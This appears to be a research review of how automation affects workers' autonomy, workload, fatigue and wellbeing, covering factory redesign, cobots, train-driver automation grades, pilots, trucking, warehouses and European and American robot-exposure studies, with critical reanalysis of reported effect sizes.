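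A larger study gives some support to the second explanation. Bambra and colleagues describe Parker's 2003 study of lean production, which extends just-in-time methods by cutting wasted time and standardising tasks. Parker followed 368 British factory workers over three years, with a comparison group. Under all three versions of lean production, workers had less autonomy and used their skills less, and their job anxiety rose. In another lean production study, workers had less control over timing and faced higher demands but reported no more strain than a comparison group. The reviewers thought this might be because the workers had also received a pay rise.

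The effects of just-in-time also vary. In a study linked to Jackson and Martin's, which followed the system through two phases of 14 and four months, workers gained control over timing and methods and felt better supported by colleagues. Parker suggests that one way this can happen is for a team to take joint control over scheduling when its members can no longer set their own pace individually.

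Two studies in the review are closer to automation in the ordinary sense. Fredriksson and colleagues (2001) followed 102 workers at a Swedish factory that automated a production line, partly to reduce its need for skilled labour. Workers did a narrower range of tasks and had less influence over their work. After nine months, disorders of the neck, shoulders and hands were more common and workers visited the health centre more often, although sickness absence did not change. They said they took less pride in their occupation and felt "robotised".

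Majchrzak and Cotton (1988) studied the computerisation of an American production line and found more mixed effects. The 31 workers gained control over the quality of what went into and came out of the process, but lost control over the quality of the process itself. Their work also became less predictable, and they had more chances to talk to one another. Their psychological problems and quality of life had not changed significantly a month later. The company gave them no training. They had volunteered, but the researchers suspected they did so to keep their jobs.

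The Swedish line is nearly the reverse of the 1990 redesign. Workers' responsibility shrank when new technology arrived, and the harm was to their physical health. Some of that harm presumably came from repetitive movements rather than lost influence, but the study cannot separate the two effects because both conditions changed together.

### Automated and conventional operators side by side

Short follow-ups may assess employees while they are still adjusting. Karuppan (1995), in *How stressful is the automated shopfloor?*, avoided this by studying factories where the technology had long been in place. The study compared operators of computer-controlled machines and robots with operators of conventional machines.

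Automation did not seem to create additional stress, but the sources of stress differed. Workers with automated machines suffered more from having too much to do and from the psychological demands of the work, while those with conventional machines suffered more from inadequate support and uncertainty about their role. Both groups had fairly little control.

An overall stress score would have hidden this difference. Clearer instructions would help operators of conventional machines more than operators of automated ones, who need a lighter workload or more control over it. Karuppan's study cannot establish that automation caused the difference, because workers were not randomly assigned to machines. Employers may have put their more capable staff on the new equipment, and people who disliked it may have left before the survey.

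The same problem affects *Attitudes towards advanced manufacturing technology (AMT)* (Martin, 1988), a survey of 115 employees at a large English microelectronics company. Employees who worked with the new computer-based technology viewed it more favourably than those who did not, whatever their skill level. Those who worked with it and were also highly involved in their jobs viewed it most favourably.

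### How far the results travel

The before-and-after studies are small, and the better-designed ones are mostly about production systems rather than machines:

| Study | What changed | Workers | Last follow-up | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majchrzak and Cotton (1988) | Computerised line | 31 | 1 month | No |
| Wall and colleagues (1990) | Operators fix faults | 19 | 50 days | No |
| Jackson and Martin (1996) | Just-in-time | 44 | 7 months | Yes |
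| Fredriksson and colleagues (2001) | Automated line, fewer tasks | 102 | 9 months | No |
| Parker (2003) | Lean production | 368 | 3 years | Yes |

Fifty days is long enough to see machines stop less often, but early gains in wellbeing can fade after that. When another British factory set up self-managing work groups in the 1980s, employees' mental health had improved after six months, but the improvement was gone after 30 months, according to Bambra and colleagues. Nobody knows whether the 19 assembly operators' satisfaction lasted any longer.

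Studies of several companies can partly check findings from one plant. For *New technology and job design*, Burnes (1988) spent three years examining how nine engineering companies introduced computer-controlled machine tools. He argued that the technology did not determine the jobs, and that managers' values and competence and each company's existing structures and practices mattered more. If he is right, the 1990 factory shows what operator control can do where managers are prepared to train people and let them use the training, and the gains are likely to be smaller where managers only announce the change.

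*Integrated manufacturing, empowerment, and company performance* (Patterson, West and Wall, 2004) covers 80 manufacturers. Companies that made more combined use of advanced technology, just-in-time production and quality management also tended to have more enriched jobs and more skilled employees. This counts against the view that modern manufacturing generally deskills work. However, the finding is an association between companies, and well-run firms may do more of all these things. It is also compatible with Jackson and Martin's results, since a worker can gain tasks while losing control over the pace of work.

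The age of the evidence is a harder limitation to judge. Operators in 1990 could learn to prevent faults because they could control the causes. If only the supplier can diagnose a newer system's faults, giving operators responsibility would recreate the conditions for strain, because they would answer for stoppages they could not prevent.

### Collaborative robots

Collaborative robots, or cobots, work next to people and share tasks with them, whereas older industrial robots usually stand behind a fence. In a discussion of warehouses, Kowalski (2025) writes that critics expect cobots to reduce autonomy and let managers control workers more intrusively, while supporters expect them to take over undesirable tasks and give workers more control over their jobs.

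Few studies have tested these expectations on a factory floor. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a systematic review of 46 studies published between 2009 and 2024, found that most took place in laboratories, usually with male students or laboratory staff aged about 29. Such experiments can show whether one way of sharing a task is more tiring than another, but they reveal little about job satisfaction, because a student who spends an hour with a cobot has no production target or shift pattern and will not keep working with it.

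*Achieving Meaningful Collaboration* (2025) makes a related complaint, that much research on cobots and workers' needs is hypothetical or retrospective. Its researchers shadowed workers on a workshop floor and designed a blending task with them, then built a laboratory version in which the worker's and the robot's roles can vary. Like the 1990 redesign, this setup can hold the machine constant while changing who does what. *Collaborative welding robots and their impact on welders' work experience* (2026) is retrospective, using interviews and observation at three British sites after the robots had arrived. These methods can capture what welders think of the change in far more detail than a questionnaire, but they rely on welders' memory of the job before the robots.

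*Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces* (2025) compared small and medium-sized manufacturers and found that production units with cobots did not always perform better. The firms still considered cobots strategically useful, for example for coping with labour shortages. A firm that buys a cobot because it can't find staff has less reason to replace its existing workers with it.

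Workers may still fear being replaced. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Dual-Edged Sword Effect of Human–Robot Collaboration on Migrant Workers' Well-Being*, surveyed 382 migrant workers in Chinese manufacturing in two stages. Workers who perceived more collaboration with robots were more likely to regard their work as decent, which was associated with higher wellbeing. They were also more anxious about losing their jobs to robots, which was associated with lower wellbeing. The survey measured perceptions and did not follow a factory before and after it introduced robots, so it cannot show that the robots caused either effect. Still, most of the older redesign research leaves out job insecurity, which could change how workers respond to the same offer of responsibility. An operator who suspects that the machine will soon replace her may see training in fault repair as a sign that her job is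 safe for now, or as a request to help the machine take it over.

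## Simulator and workplace studies in transport

The factory operators who learned to repair their own machines became able to fix the faults they were responsible for. Automation usually gives drivers less control over what they are responsible for. Software takes over the steering or the speed, and the driver watches it and steps in if something goes wrong, but is still responsible for safety. Bainbridge thought people could hardly do this kind of job well. Much of the transport research testing this idea is on train drivers.

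### Grades of automation

Railways divide automation into four grades, GoA1 to GoA4. This table draws on Niels Brandenburger's *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation* (2022):

| Grade | Who controls the speed | Who watches the track | Staff on board who run the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver, while software enforces the speed limits | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Software | Driver, who also watches the instruments | Driver |
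| 3 | Software | Software | Attendant, who checks the doors |
| 4 | Software | Software | None |

The biggest change in the driver's own work comes between grades 1 and 2. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) compared the two grades task by task for a passenger train in northern Sweden. Their *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* was written for Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership. At grade 1, the driver accelerates, brakes for stations and brakes earlier when fallen leaves make the rails slippery. At grade 2, software receives the route and timetable, works out an energy-saving speed profile and stops the train at each platform. The driver closes the doors, watches the displays and the track, and takes over if the software fails or the train enters a zone where the software isn't allowed to drive. If the driver doesn't take over, the emergency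 brakes come on.

Dressler and colleagues expect grade 2 drivers to make fewer decisions but carry more responsibility for safety-critical ones. They base this forecast on current tasks and earlier research because the line still runs at grade 1. Netherlands Railways began grade 2 trials in 2019, and its conference abstract *Driver Journey* also describes the grade 2 driver as "still fully responsible".

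In *Der Train Operator* (2017), Brandenburger, Naumann and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center object to this arrangement. They argue that whoever carries out an action should also be responsible for it, so if an automated system sets the speed, that system should be responsible for keeping it safe. In practice, this responsibility would presumably fall to the supplier or the railway company. The system would also have to detect its own limits and request help. A remote train operator in a control room would then drive the train and be responsible for it only until handing it back.

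### Too little to do

Cognitive underload occurs when a task demands so little that the person doing it performs worse. *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers* (Robinson, Waters and colleagues, 2015) cites one explanation from earlier research: people's available attention shrinks to fit an easy task, so they have too little to cope when the task suddenly becomes hard.

Most workload questionnaires can't detect underload because their scales don't mark an ideal level. A score of 30 out of 100 could mean a comfortable job or a dull one. *Automation in Railway Operations* (Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich et al., 2018) used a scale from 0 to 200, on which 100 is the level the person considers ideal. The study tested 29 train drivers and, in a separate simulator, 13 signallers, who set the routes trains take.

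| Work | Average workload (100 is ideal) |
|---|---|
| Signallers setting routes by hand | 103 |
| Signallers watching automatic route setting | 82 |
| Drivers with conventional train protection | 96 |
| Drivers with signals on a cab display, controlling speed by hand | 75 |
| Drivers with signals on a cab display and automatic speed control | 66 |

Drivers and signallers were both underloaded when they worked with automation, drivers more so. Most of the drop in drivers' workload came when signals moved from the trackside to a display in the cab, before software took over speed control. The type of route may explain part of this drop, because drivers used conventional protection on a rural section and the cab display on high-speed sections.

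The further drop from 75 to 66 was not statistically significant. It was about a third of a standard deviation, and with groups of 14 and 15 drivers, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The result therefore does not show whether automatic speed control adds to underload.

Monitoring may also affect performance. In another simulator study from the German Aerospace Center, drivers who monitored an automated high-speed train reacted more slowly to unexpected critical events than drivers who controlled the train by hand.

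Keeping drivers busier may help them feel more alert without improving their driving. Robinson and colleagues had ten drivers complete two undemanding runs in a British training simulator. During one run, an experimenter asked them questions about their task at fixed intervals. The drivers reported a higher workload on that run and took longer to become sleepy, but the researchers found no difference in speed keeping or in responses to critical events. The drivers may have made an extra effort on the run without questions, which would be harder to sustain over a career than for an hour. The simulator also measured reaction times only coarsely.

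Railways could instead give drivers some of the driving back. Brandenburger and Naumann (2018), in *The Impact of Railway Automation on Train Driver Tasks and Skills*, suggest compulsory periods of manual driving, much as Bainbridge did for process operators, along with frequent simulator practice and joint discussions of past disruptions. They also report 21 ratings of the abilities a grade 2 driver needs, in which dependability and perseverance ranked highest, ahead of reaction time and precise control. People who became drivers because they enjoy handling a train may not be the best suited to this monitoring role.

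### Two fatigue studies that seem to disagree

The studies of fatigue appear to contradict each other. Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017), in *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation*, put 26 train drivers in a simulator for two hours and measured their fatigue with questionnaires and physiological recordings. Fatigue rose over time on every measure, but was no worse in automated than in manual driving.

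In *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation*, Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp (2019) assigned 32 professional drivers to different grades of automation, again for two hours. Fatigue rose over time here too, but drivers working at a high grade were less tired and reported a higher workload than those at an intermediate grade. The researchers concluded that high grades of automation might ease the long-standing problem of fatigue among train drivers.

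The results are compatible because the two studies compared different jobs. In the 2017 study, drivers either drove a train by hand or supervised the software that drove it. Manual driving can be monotonous too, especially on long, uniform routes, so removing control of the speed may not have made the two hours much duller. Brandenburger and his colleagues later suggested another reason for the lack of a difference. Automatic driving was new to the participants, and curiosity may have kept them awake.

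In the 2019 study, the people at the high grade worked as remote train operators instead of in a cab. They monitored automated trains and drove them by hand when the system prompted them to during a disruption. In *From GoA2 to Remote Operation*, Naumann and Brandenburger say this job can include planning, watching traffic across an area, diagnosing faults, talking to passengers and driving slowly enough to stop for anything visible on the track. The 2019 result therefore suggests that solving problems for several trains is less tiring than watching one. It gives no reason to think that supervising a train from the cab becomes less tiring as the software improves.

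The remote operators may even have welcomed the higher workload, since the cab drivers in the 29-driver study had a workload far below their ideal. But the questionnaire in the 2019 study had no ideal point, so it can't show whether the remote operators had about the right amount to do or too much.

Brandenburger (2021), in *Remote Control of Automation*, drew on several of these laboratory studies and attributed the pattern to monotony. Intermediate grades of automation made work more monotonous, which worsened workload, fatigue and performance, while remote operation made it less monotonous. This explanation fits the 2019 results better than the 2017 ones, where automation made no difference to fatigue. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich (2024), in *Automation in Railway*, nevertheless cite *Countering Train Driver Fatigue* for their statement that pure monitoring leads to monotony and fatigue,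 although drivers in that study tired whether they monitored or drove by hand.

How often trains need help strongly affects how interesting remote operation is, and in a simulator the experimenter sets that rate. Suppose each automated train needs help once every 50 hours. An operator with 10 trains gets a call every five hours on average, and one with 100 trains every half hour. The first operator has a job much like the grade 2 driver's, while the second may struggle to keep up when two trains need help at once. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich warn that remote operators who only watch between disruptions face the same risk of monotony as grade 2 drivers. They suggest giving operators some of the dispatcher's tasks, or some manual driving when nothing is wrong.

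### Extra work in the control room

Automating the driver's task can also change the jobs of people who never board the train. Dressler and colleagues report a Dutch simulation with seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers, who set routes and handle incidents, and six network controllers, who reroute and cancel trains. Each team worked through one scenario with delays and another with a disruption, first with today's trains and then with grade 2 trains. Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale:

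| Role | Delays, today | Delays, grade 2 | Disruption, today | Disruption, grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The drivers' workload hardly changed, although only three of them gave a rating for grade 2 with delays. The controllers' workload increased, and the increase was statistically significant in the delay scenario. Traffic controllers currently deal with a late train by changing the time at which its route is set, without changing the published timetable. The automatic trains followed the planned times, so automating the driving unintentionally gave network controllers the extra work of rewriting the plan whenever a train ran late.

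Participants always completed the Grade 2 session second, when they already knew the scenarios and found them easier. This should have lowered their workload, so the order of the sessions is unlikely to explain the increase. The increase might instead be due to unfamiliar and unfinished software. The traffic management system could not yet detect conflicts between trains, and technical faults stopped some sessions. The result is a reason for caution about introducing automatic trains before the control room is ready, but it is a poor guide to controllers' workload once the control room is ready.

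In discussions afterwards, drivers named boredom, reduced attention and loss of skill as risks. Some wanted the display to show when the software was going to brake, because they could be held accountable for its errors. Five of the seven accepted that the railway might have to make automatic driving compulsory, but some drivers said they might leave the profession if they had to use it all the time. All seven were test drivers who had tried such systems before, so other drivers may feel differently.

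### What a simulator leaves out

A remark about leaving the profession concerns aspects of the job that a simulator can't reproduce. The 29 drivers in the German workload study each received 30 euros and their travel expenses, regardless of how automation might later affect their occupation. At work, an employer could decide that monitoring deserves lower pay than driving or needs less training. Drivers could lose standing among colleagues who still drive by hand, or expect grade 3 automation to remove them from the cab. Any of these could affect job satisfaction more than two hours of boredom in a simulator would.

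Short simulator studies also fail to capture habituation. Someone who has supervised a reliable system for months has learned that checking it almost never reveals anything, while a first-time volunteer is curious and expects the experimenter to stage an emergency. These studies therefore probably underestimate boredom and inattention. They may also overestimate the effort of using unfamiliar displays, since that effort usually fades as people get used to them.

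*Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) followed eight safety operators on a real self-driving shuttle service for two months. The operators reported being clearly sleepy in only 1% of shifts, although they had slept less than six hours before 27% of them, and they rarely reported stress. In a separate test on complex stretches of road, however, they failed to look right in 38% of the situations that called for it and behind the vehicle in 58%. These results suggest that operators can stay awake and still miss necessary checks, and that a wellbeing survey would have shown few problems with the job.

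The best field evidence on drivers' job design concerns a much milder technology. Schnücker, Salge and Onnasch (2025), in *Exploring the influence of job characteristics*, studied a phone app at a German railway company that told drivers when to cut the power and coast to save energy. They compared 16 drivers who used the app with 18 on routes without it, and gave both groups Hackman and Oldham's questionnaire before and after. Neither the drivers' ratings of their jobs nor their job satisfaction changed significantly.

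The study does not show that automation leaves drivers' jobs unchanged, because the app only gave advice, drivers could mute it, and on average they followed just 38% of its suggestions. The researchers think compulsory use might have had a larger effect. The study collected driving data for five months, but drivers could fill in the second questionnaire after as few as eight trips, so it provides little evidence about long-term satisfaction. With groups this small, it could also have missed small or moderate changes.

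The study's more interesting result suggests that drivers' experience of their jobs affects how they respond to the technology. Drivers who felt that they completed a whole piece of work followed more of the advice (a correlation of 0.57), and those who were more satisfied with their jobs found the app more useful (0.65). The researchers looked for these links only after their main hypothesis failed, and tested many at once, so the links need confirming. If they hold, drivers whose work has been reduced to monitoring may be less willing to cooperate with the next system their railway introduces.

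### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Airline pilots have supervised automation for far longer than most train drivers, so studies of pilots offer better evidence on habituation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks.

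This refines the general finding that pilots lose manual skills. It also suggests that short spells of hand flying would not be enough, since a pilot can practise moving the controls while the computer still navigates. The study was small and did not follow the same pilots over time, so it can't establish that automation caused the weaknesses.

Schnücker and colleagues describe research by Rieth (2022) that asked air traffic controllers about their jobs. In interviews, controllers said that automation had reduced the variety of skills they used and the significance of their work. In a later questionnaire, controllers in more automated workplaces reported less autonomy than those in less automated ones. According to the job characteristics model, these changes should lower motivation. However, the workplaces may also have differed in other ways, such as how much traffic they handled.

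### Truck drivers and warehouse staff

One kind of automation in trucking records drivers' hours but leaves the driving to them. Since December 2017, the United States has required most long-haul truck drivers to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time. Drivers could falsify a paper log when they had to wait at a loading dock, but the device makes that much harder.

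Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, found that drivers broke the limits on working hours less often after the rule took effect. However, accidents did not fall, and inspectors recorded more unsafe driving, such as speeding, particularly at small carriers. A likely reason is that the rule made it harder to meet tight schedules by working past the limits but did not loosen the schedules, so drivers made up the time by driving faster. In Karasek's terms, they had less control over their work while demands stayed high. The study measured drivers' conduct but not how they felt.

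Automation can also increase the pace of work for workers who don't monitor machines. In many of Amazon's warehouses, robots bring the shelves to workers, who stand and pick items instead of walking the aisles. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found fewer severe injuries but more minor ones in the company's robotic warehouses. Less walking and heavy handling could explain the drop in severe injuries, and faster, more repetitive picking could explain the increase in minor ones.

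Official statistics group warehouse staff with drivers, under "transportation and storage" in Europe and "transportation and warehousing" in the United States. An average for this group combines workers who have too little to do because of automation with workers who are rushed by it. Average workload may therefore stay the same even if drivers become more bored and warehouse staff come under more pressure.

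## National data on robots, AI and workers' wellbeing

Most of the factory and railway studies follow a few dozen people. Economists instead combine surveys of thousands of workers with national counts of industrial robots. With samples this large, they can detect effects that a study of one workplace would miss. However, they usually don't know whether a given worker has ever used a robot.

### Matching robots to workers

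The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, estimates how many robots each industry operates in each country. Surveys record each worker's country and industry, so researchers can match workers to these estimates. If a packer and an accountant at the same Greek dairy answered a European survey in 2015, researchers would give both the same number, the recent growth in robots per 10,000 workers in the Greek food industry.

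Researchers usually calculate robots per worker by dividing the number of robots by the number of workers in an earlier year. Otherwise, an industry that dismissed half its staff would seem to have doubled its use of robots, even if it had bought none.

Studies often match workers to robot data only crudely. *Industrial robots and workers' well-being in Europe* (Bogusz and Bellani, 2025) treats all manufacturing as one industry, so car workers and textile workers in the same country get the same figure, although Europe's vehicle industry has about 200 times as many robots per worker as its textile industry. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* (Schwabe and Castellacci, 2020), a study of Norway, had no record of where each robot was, so it divided the national total among regions according to employment. It reports that Norwegian farming, forestry and fishing had 14 industrial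 robots in 2017, while industry had more than 1,100. National robot data are therefore mostly evidence about factories, even when the survey covers the whole workforce.

An industry may also buy robots for reasons that affect its staff. For example, a struggling industry may automate to save money and overwork its employees at the same time, and a simple comparison would then attribute the effects of overwork to the robots. Researchers usually address this with the instrumental variable described earlier, robot growth in the same industry abroad. Bad management at Greek dairies should not affect how many robots German dairies buy. If robot use grows in both countries, it is probably because robots have become cheaper or better.

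Bias can remain even with the instrument. People who care about meaningful work may avoid industries with many robots, regardless of how robots affect the jobs there. Lasting differences between industries can also bias the results. If work in car plants is less meaningful than other work in every country, and car plants also install the most robots in every country, robot growth abroad will predict less meaningful work at home even if robots have no effect on it.

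### Meaning and autonomy

*Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) is the most detailed study of motivation. It covers about 26,000 workers in 20 European countries and 14 industries, surveyed in 2010, 2015 and 2021. It includes farming, mining, construction and education but excludes most services.

The meaningfulness index combines how often workers feel they have done their work well and how often they feel it is useful. The autonomy index combines three yes-or-no questions on whether workers can choose the order, methods and speed of their tasks. Both indices have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

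Nikolova and colleagues report that doubling the number of robots an industry adds over four years, relative to its workforce, lowers meaningfulness by 0.9% and autonomy by 1%. They also estimate declines of 0.6% in workers' sense of competence and 0.3% in their sense of support from colleagues and managers. These two estimates are less reliable because neither remains statistically significant after they adjust for how easily each industry's work could move abroad. The same adjustment reduces the effects on meaningfulness and autonomy by about a third.

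### How large the effect is

Nikolova and colleagues illustrate these percentages by imagining the food industry matching the vehicle industry's use of robots, which they describe as a 7.5-fold increase. They multiply 750 by 0.009 and conclude that meaningfulness would fall by 6.8%. The same method gives a 7.5% fall in autonomy.

These figures are too high, because the effect in their model does not grow in proportion to the number of robots. They transform robot growth, $x$, with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves much like a logarithm but also accepts zero and negative values:

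$$\operatorname{IHS}(x) = \ln\left(x + \sqrt{x^2 + 1}\right)$$

Unless $x$ is very small, each doubling of $x$ adds about 0.69 to this quantity. The estimated coefficient for meaningfulness is −0.459, so a doubling lowers the index by 0.459 × 0.69, or about 0.32 points, which is 0.6% of the average of 50. For autonomy, the fall is 0.35 points, or 0.7%. The published figures of 0.9% and 1% come from scaling up the effect of a 1% increase in robotisation, which is only roughly accurate for a change as large as a doubling.

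From 2016 to 2020, the food industry added about 20 robots per 10,000 workers and the vehicle industry about 171. The transformed values are 3.69 and 5.84, a difference of 2.15. Multiplying this difference by the coefficients gives a fall of about 1 point in meaningfulness and 1.1 points in autonomy, or roughly 2% each. Going from 20 to 171 is about three doublings, so even at 0.9% per doubling, meaningfulness would fall by less than 3%.

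The correction is even larger for agriculture. Nikolova and colleagues estimate that meaningfulness would fall by 13% if agriculture became as robotised as the plastics and chemicals industry. With the logarithm applied, the fall is again under 3%.

A fall of 1 point is a tenth of a standard deviation, half the size that researchers conventionally call small. Few workers would notice it, but it could still matter in total because millions of people work in these industries.

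Differences between industries other than robot use may also explain part of this small effect. The model adjusts for stable differences between countries but not between industries, so it partly compares people who work in car plants with people who work in schools. Each industry's average scores changed little over the period, although robots became much more common in most industries. Adjusting for work that could move abroad changed the estimate, which also suggests that other industry differences contribute to the result.

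### Repetitive work and computers

The average effect on autonomy conceals large differences between workers. The table shows the change in index points when robot growth doubles, calculated from the estimates of Nikolova and colleagues:

| Workers | Autonomy | Meaningfulness |
|---|---|---|
| With repetitive hand or arm movements | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| Without repetitive movements | −0.08 | −0.27 |
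| Who don't work with a computer | −0.90 | −0.32 |
| Who work with a computer | +0.14 | −0.25 |
| Without higher education | −0.45 | −0.27 |
| With higher education | −0.11 | −0.48 |

Workers with repetitive tasks account for almost all of the fall in autonomy. Among people who work with a computer, robots have no negative effect on autonomy. Meaningfulness falls in every group, and the differences between groups are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

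Nikolova and colleagues interpret working with a computer as controlling the machine. This fits the British factory redesign, in which operators became more satisfied when they took over fault repair. But the survey recorded only whether people worked with a computer, which would include the accountant at the dairy, who never goes near a robot. The result may therefore mean that control protects autonomy, or that robots don't affect the autonomy of office staff. Only the first explanation would give an employer a reason to give robot operators control of the machines.

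The link with autonomy may also have weakened. It was clear in 2010 and 2015 but close to zero in 2021, although Nikolova and colleagues describe the 2021 effect as positive. They suggest that workers may have adapted. But the survey had also changed. Interviewers telephoned people during the pandemic instead of visiting them, and 54% of respondents had higher education, compared with about 30% in earlier years. The link with meaningfulness did not change significantly.

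### Fear of replacement

Robots could also affect workers who never use one, by making them fear for their jobs. Schwabe and Castellacci investigated this with surveys of 10,051 Norwegian workers between 2016 and 2019. They treated a yes to the question "Do you think some of your current tasks could be done by machine ..." as fear of replacement. This is a loose measure, since someone who would be glad to hand over some tasks would also say yes, but workers who said yes were more likely to worry about losing their job.

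Forty per cent of workers said yes. The abstract attributes this whole figure to automation, but the paper's results don't support that. According to the estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots raised the share by only about 2.6 percentage points.

Fear is estimated to lower job satisfaction by 0.76 points on a five-point scale, or about 0.9 of a standard deviation, so it may seriously harm the workers who feel it. However, in these data, each standard deviation of exposure to robots raises the share of workers who are afraid by only 2.6 percentage points. Average job satisfaction therefore falls by just 0.02 points (0.026 × 0.76) for each standard deviation of exposure.

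Even the estimate for fear relies on the strong assumption that robots affect job satisfaction only by making people afraid. If robots also make some jobs faster or duller, the estimate wrongly includes that harm in the effect of fear. Schwabe and Castellacci argue that too few Norwegians work with robots for this to matter much. Their instrument also barely meets the usual rule of thumb for strength, so the estimate could be far from the true value.

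The researchers conclude that the harm falls on workers without a university degree, but their estimate for graduates is so imprecise that the effect on them could be just as large.

Bogusz and Bellani found a different pattern in surveys of about 236,000 workers in 24 European countries between 2002 and 2018. As robots spread, workers with medium education lost wellbeing, particularly in their influence over their organisation's decisions, while workers with low and high education gained. The two studies may be compatible, because the Norwegian study's group without a degree combines people with low and medium education. Bogusz and Bellani also found stronger effects among women, and weaker effects in countries whose social policies compensate workers well.

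Fear of job loss does not seem to explain why robots are linked to less meaningful work. In Nikolova and colleagues' data, workers who thought they might soon lose their job found it less meaningful, but the link between robots and meaningfulness was about the same for workers with and without this worry.

### Work intensity and health

Robots may change the pace of work without changing workers' autonomy. Antón, Fernández-Macías and Winter-Ebmer (2023), in *Does robotization affect job quality?*, compared European regions between 1995 and 2005. They found that work became more intense, meaning faster and under more time pressure, where robots spread. They found no relevant effect on the physical environment or on workers' skills and discretion. Under Karasek's model, this rise in demands without more control should increase strain.

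This seems to conflict with the loss of autonomy that Nikolova and colleagues found. The studies cover different decades, and a regional average includes many shop and office workers, which makes a loss of autonomy among factory workers harder to detect. Or robots may never have reduced autonomy, and the later result may reflect permanent differences between industries.

Robots may also improve physical health while worsening mental health. *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health*, by Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), studied the United States and Germany. As Nikolova and colleagues summarise it, American areas with more robots had fewer workplace injuries but worse mental health and more deaths related to drugs and alcohol. In Germany, robots made jobs less physically demanding and reduced disability, but had no effect on mental health, job satisfaction or life satisfaction.

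The countries' results may differ because of what happened to people who lost their jobs. The American data cover whole local populations, including the unemployed, and other research found that robots reduced employment and wages in the United States. In Germany, new service jobs made up for the factory jobs that robots replaced. The American deaths may therefore reflect unemployment more than working alongside robots. The fall in injuries is easier to attribute to changes in the work itself, since robots take over heavy and dangerous tasks, although fewer workers may also mean fewer injuries.

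Results elsewhere vary too. *From Efficiency to Illness* (Vasiakina and Dudel, 2024) cites a Chinese study which found that workers' mental health improved as robots spread.

### Two analyses of one German panel

*Are they coming for us?* (Abeliansky and Beulmann, 2021) used the same German survey as Gihleb and colleagues, the Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year. It found that workers' mental health got worse when their industry installed more robots. The harm was greatest among men and people with routine tasks, and it seemed to come from worry about their jobs.

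The two teams made different choices at almost every step:

| | Gihleb and colleagues | Abeliansky and Beulmann |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1994–2016 | 2002–2014 |
| How they assigned robots to workers | By the worker's first recorded occupation | By the worker's industry, within manufacturing |
| Instrument for the German data | None | Robots in other advanced countries |
| Mental health measure | High psychological burden | An index |

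When exposure to robots is based on a person's first occupation, people who leave an industry because of robots still count as exposed, while a measure based on current industry can miss them. But using first occupation is less accurate for people who changed occupation long ago. The results also depend on the outcome measured, because a slight worsening in average mental health may leave very few more people with a high burden.

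Both results are compatible with a very small effect. Vasiakina and Dudel report that, in the 2024 version of the second study, a 1% increase in robots per worker went with a fall of 0.0047 points in the mental health index. If the relationship is logarithmic, a doubling of robots per worker corresponds to a fall of about a third of a point, or 0.03 of the index's usual standard deviation of 10. One analysis could easily detect an effect of this size while the other missed it. The German evidence therefore makes a large average effect on mental health unlikely, but there may be a small one.

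### Scores for automatable jobs

Many studies use automatability scores instead of counting robots. These scores estimate how easily machines could do an occupation's tasks. The best known come from Frey and Osborne, who asked experts which tasks computers would soon be able to do. Frey and Osborne assumed that computers would struggle with tasks that need fine manipulation, creativity or social skill, so a job that requires little of these gets a high score.

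In *The impact of automation and artificial intelligence on worker well-being*, Nazareno and Schiff (2021) applied these scores to 402 occupations in American surveys from 2002 to 2018. Workers in more automatable jobs had less stress but worse health, and their job satisfaction was about the same or lower. These results are weak evidence of the effects of automation, because the scores don't show whether an employer automated anything. For example, a clerk interviewed in 2002 gets a score based on what experts later expected computers to do. Karasek's model also predicts low stress without higher satisfaction in passive jobs, whether or not they are automated.

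Other research supports this objection, suggesting that automatability scores mostly identify jobs that were already dull. Jacobs, Verhofstadt and Van Ootegem (2023), in *Unravelling the Link between Automatability and Job Satisfaction*, found that Europeans in automatable jobs were less satisfied mainly because those jobs require little originality. Gorny and Woodard, cited by Nikolova and colleagues, similarly attributed the dissatisfaction to monotony and a lack of meaning rather than fear of replacement.

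Vasiakina and Dudel followed 24,381 German workers between 2013 and 2022. They classified an occupation as highly automatable if more than 70% of its tasks were routine. People in these occupations rated their health 0.026 points lower on a five-point scale and were 3.3 percentage points more likely to take sick leave during a year, but they did not visit doctors more often.

When Vasiakina and Dudel compared each worker only with themselves at other times, the differences in health and sick leave were no longer statistically significant, although a link with anxiety appeared. This test was weak because only 4.36% of the workers moved between the high-risk group and the rest. The difference in sick leave was largest for the most routine occupations. Either fear of replacement or years of repetitive work could explain that pattern.

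### Exposure to AI

Researchers often measure exposure to AI in a similar way, by judging how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. But the bias is likely to be in the opposite direction, because what AI can do overlaps heavily with the work of highly educated people, who tended to have better jobs before AI arrived.

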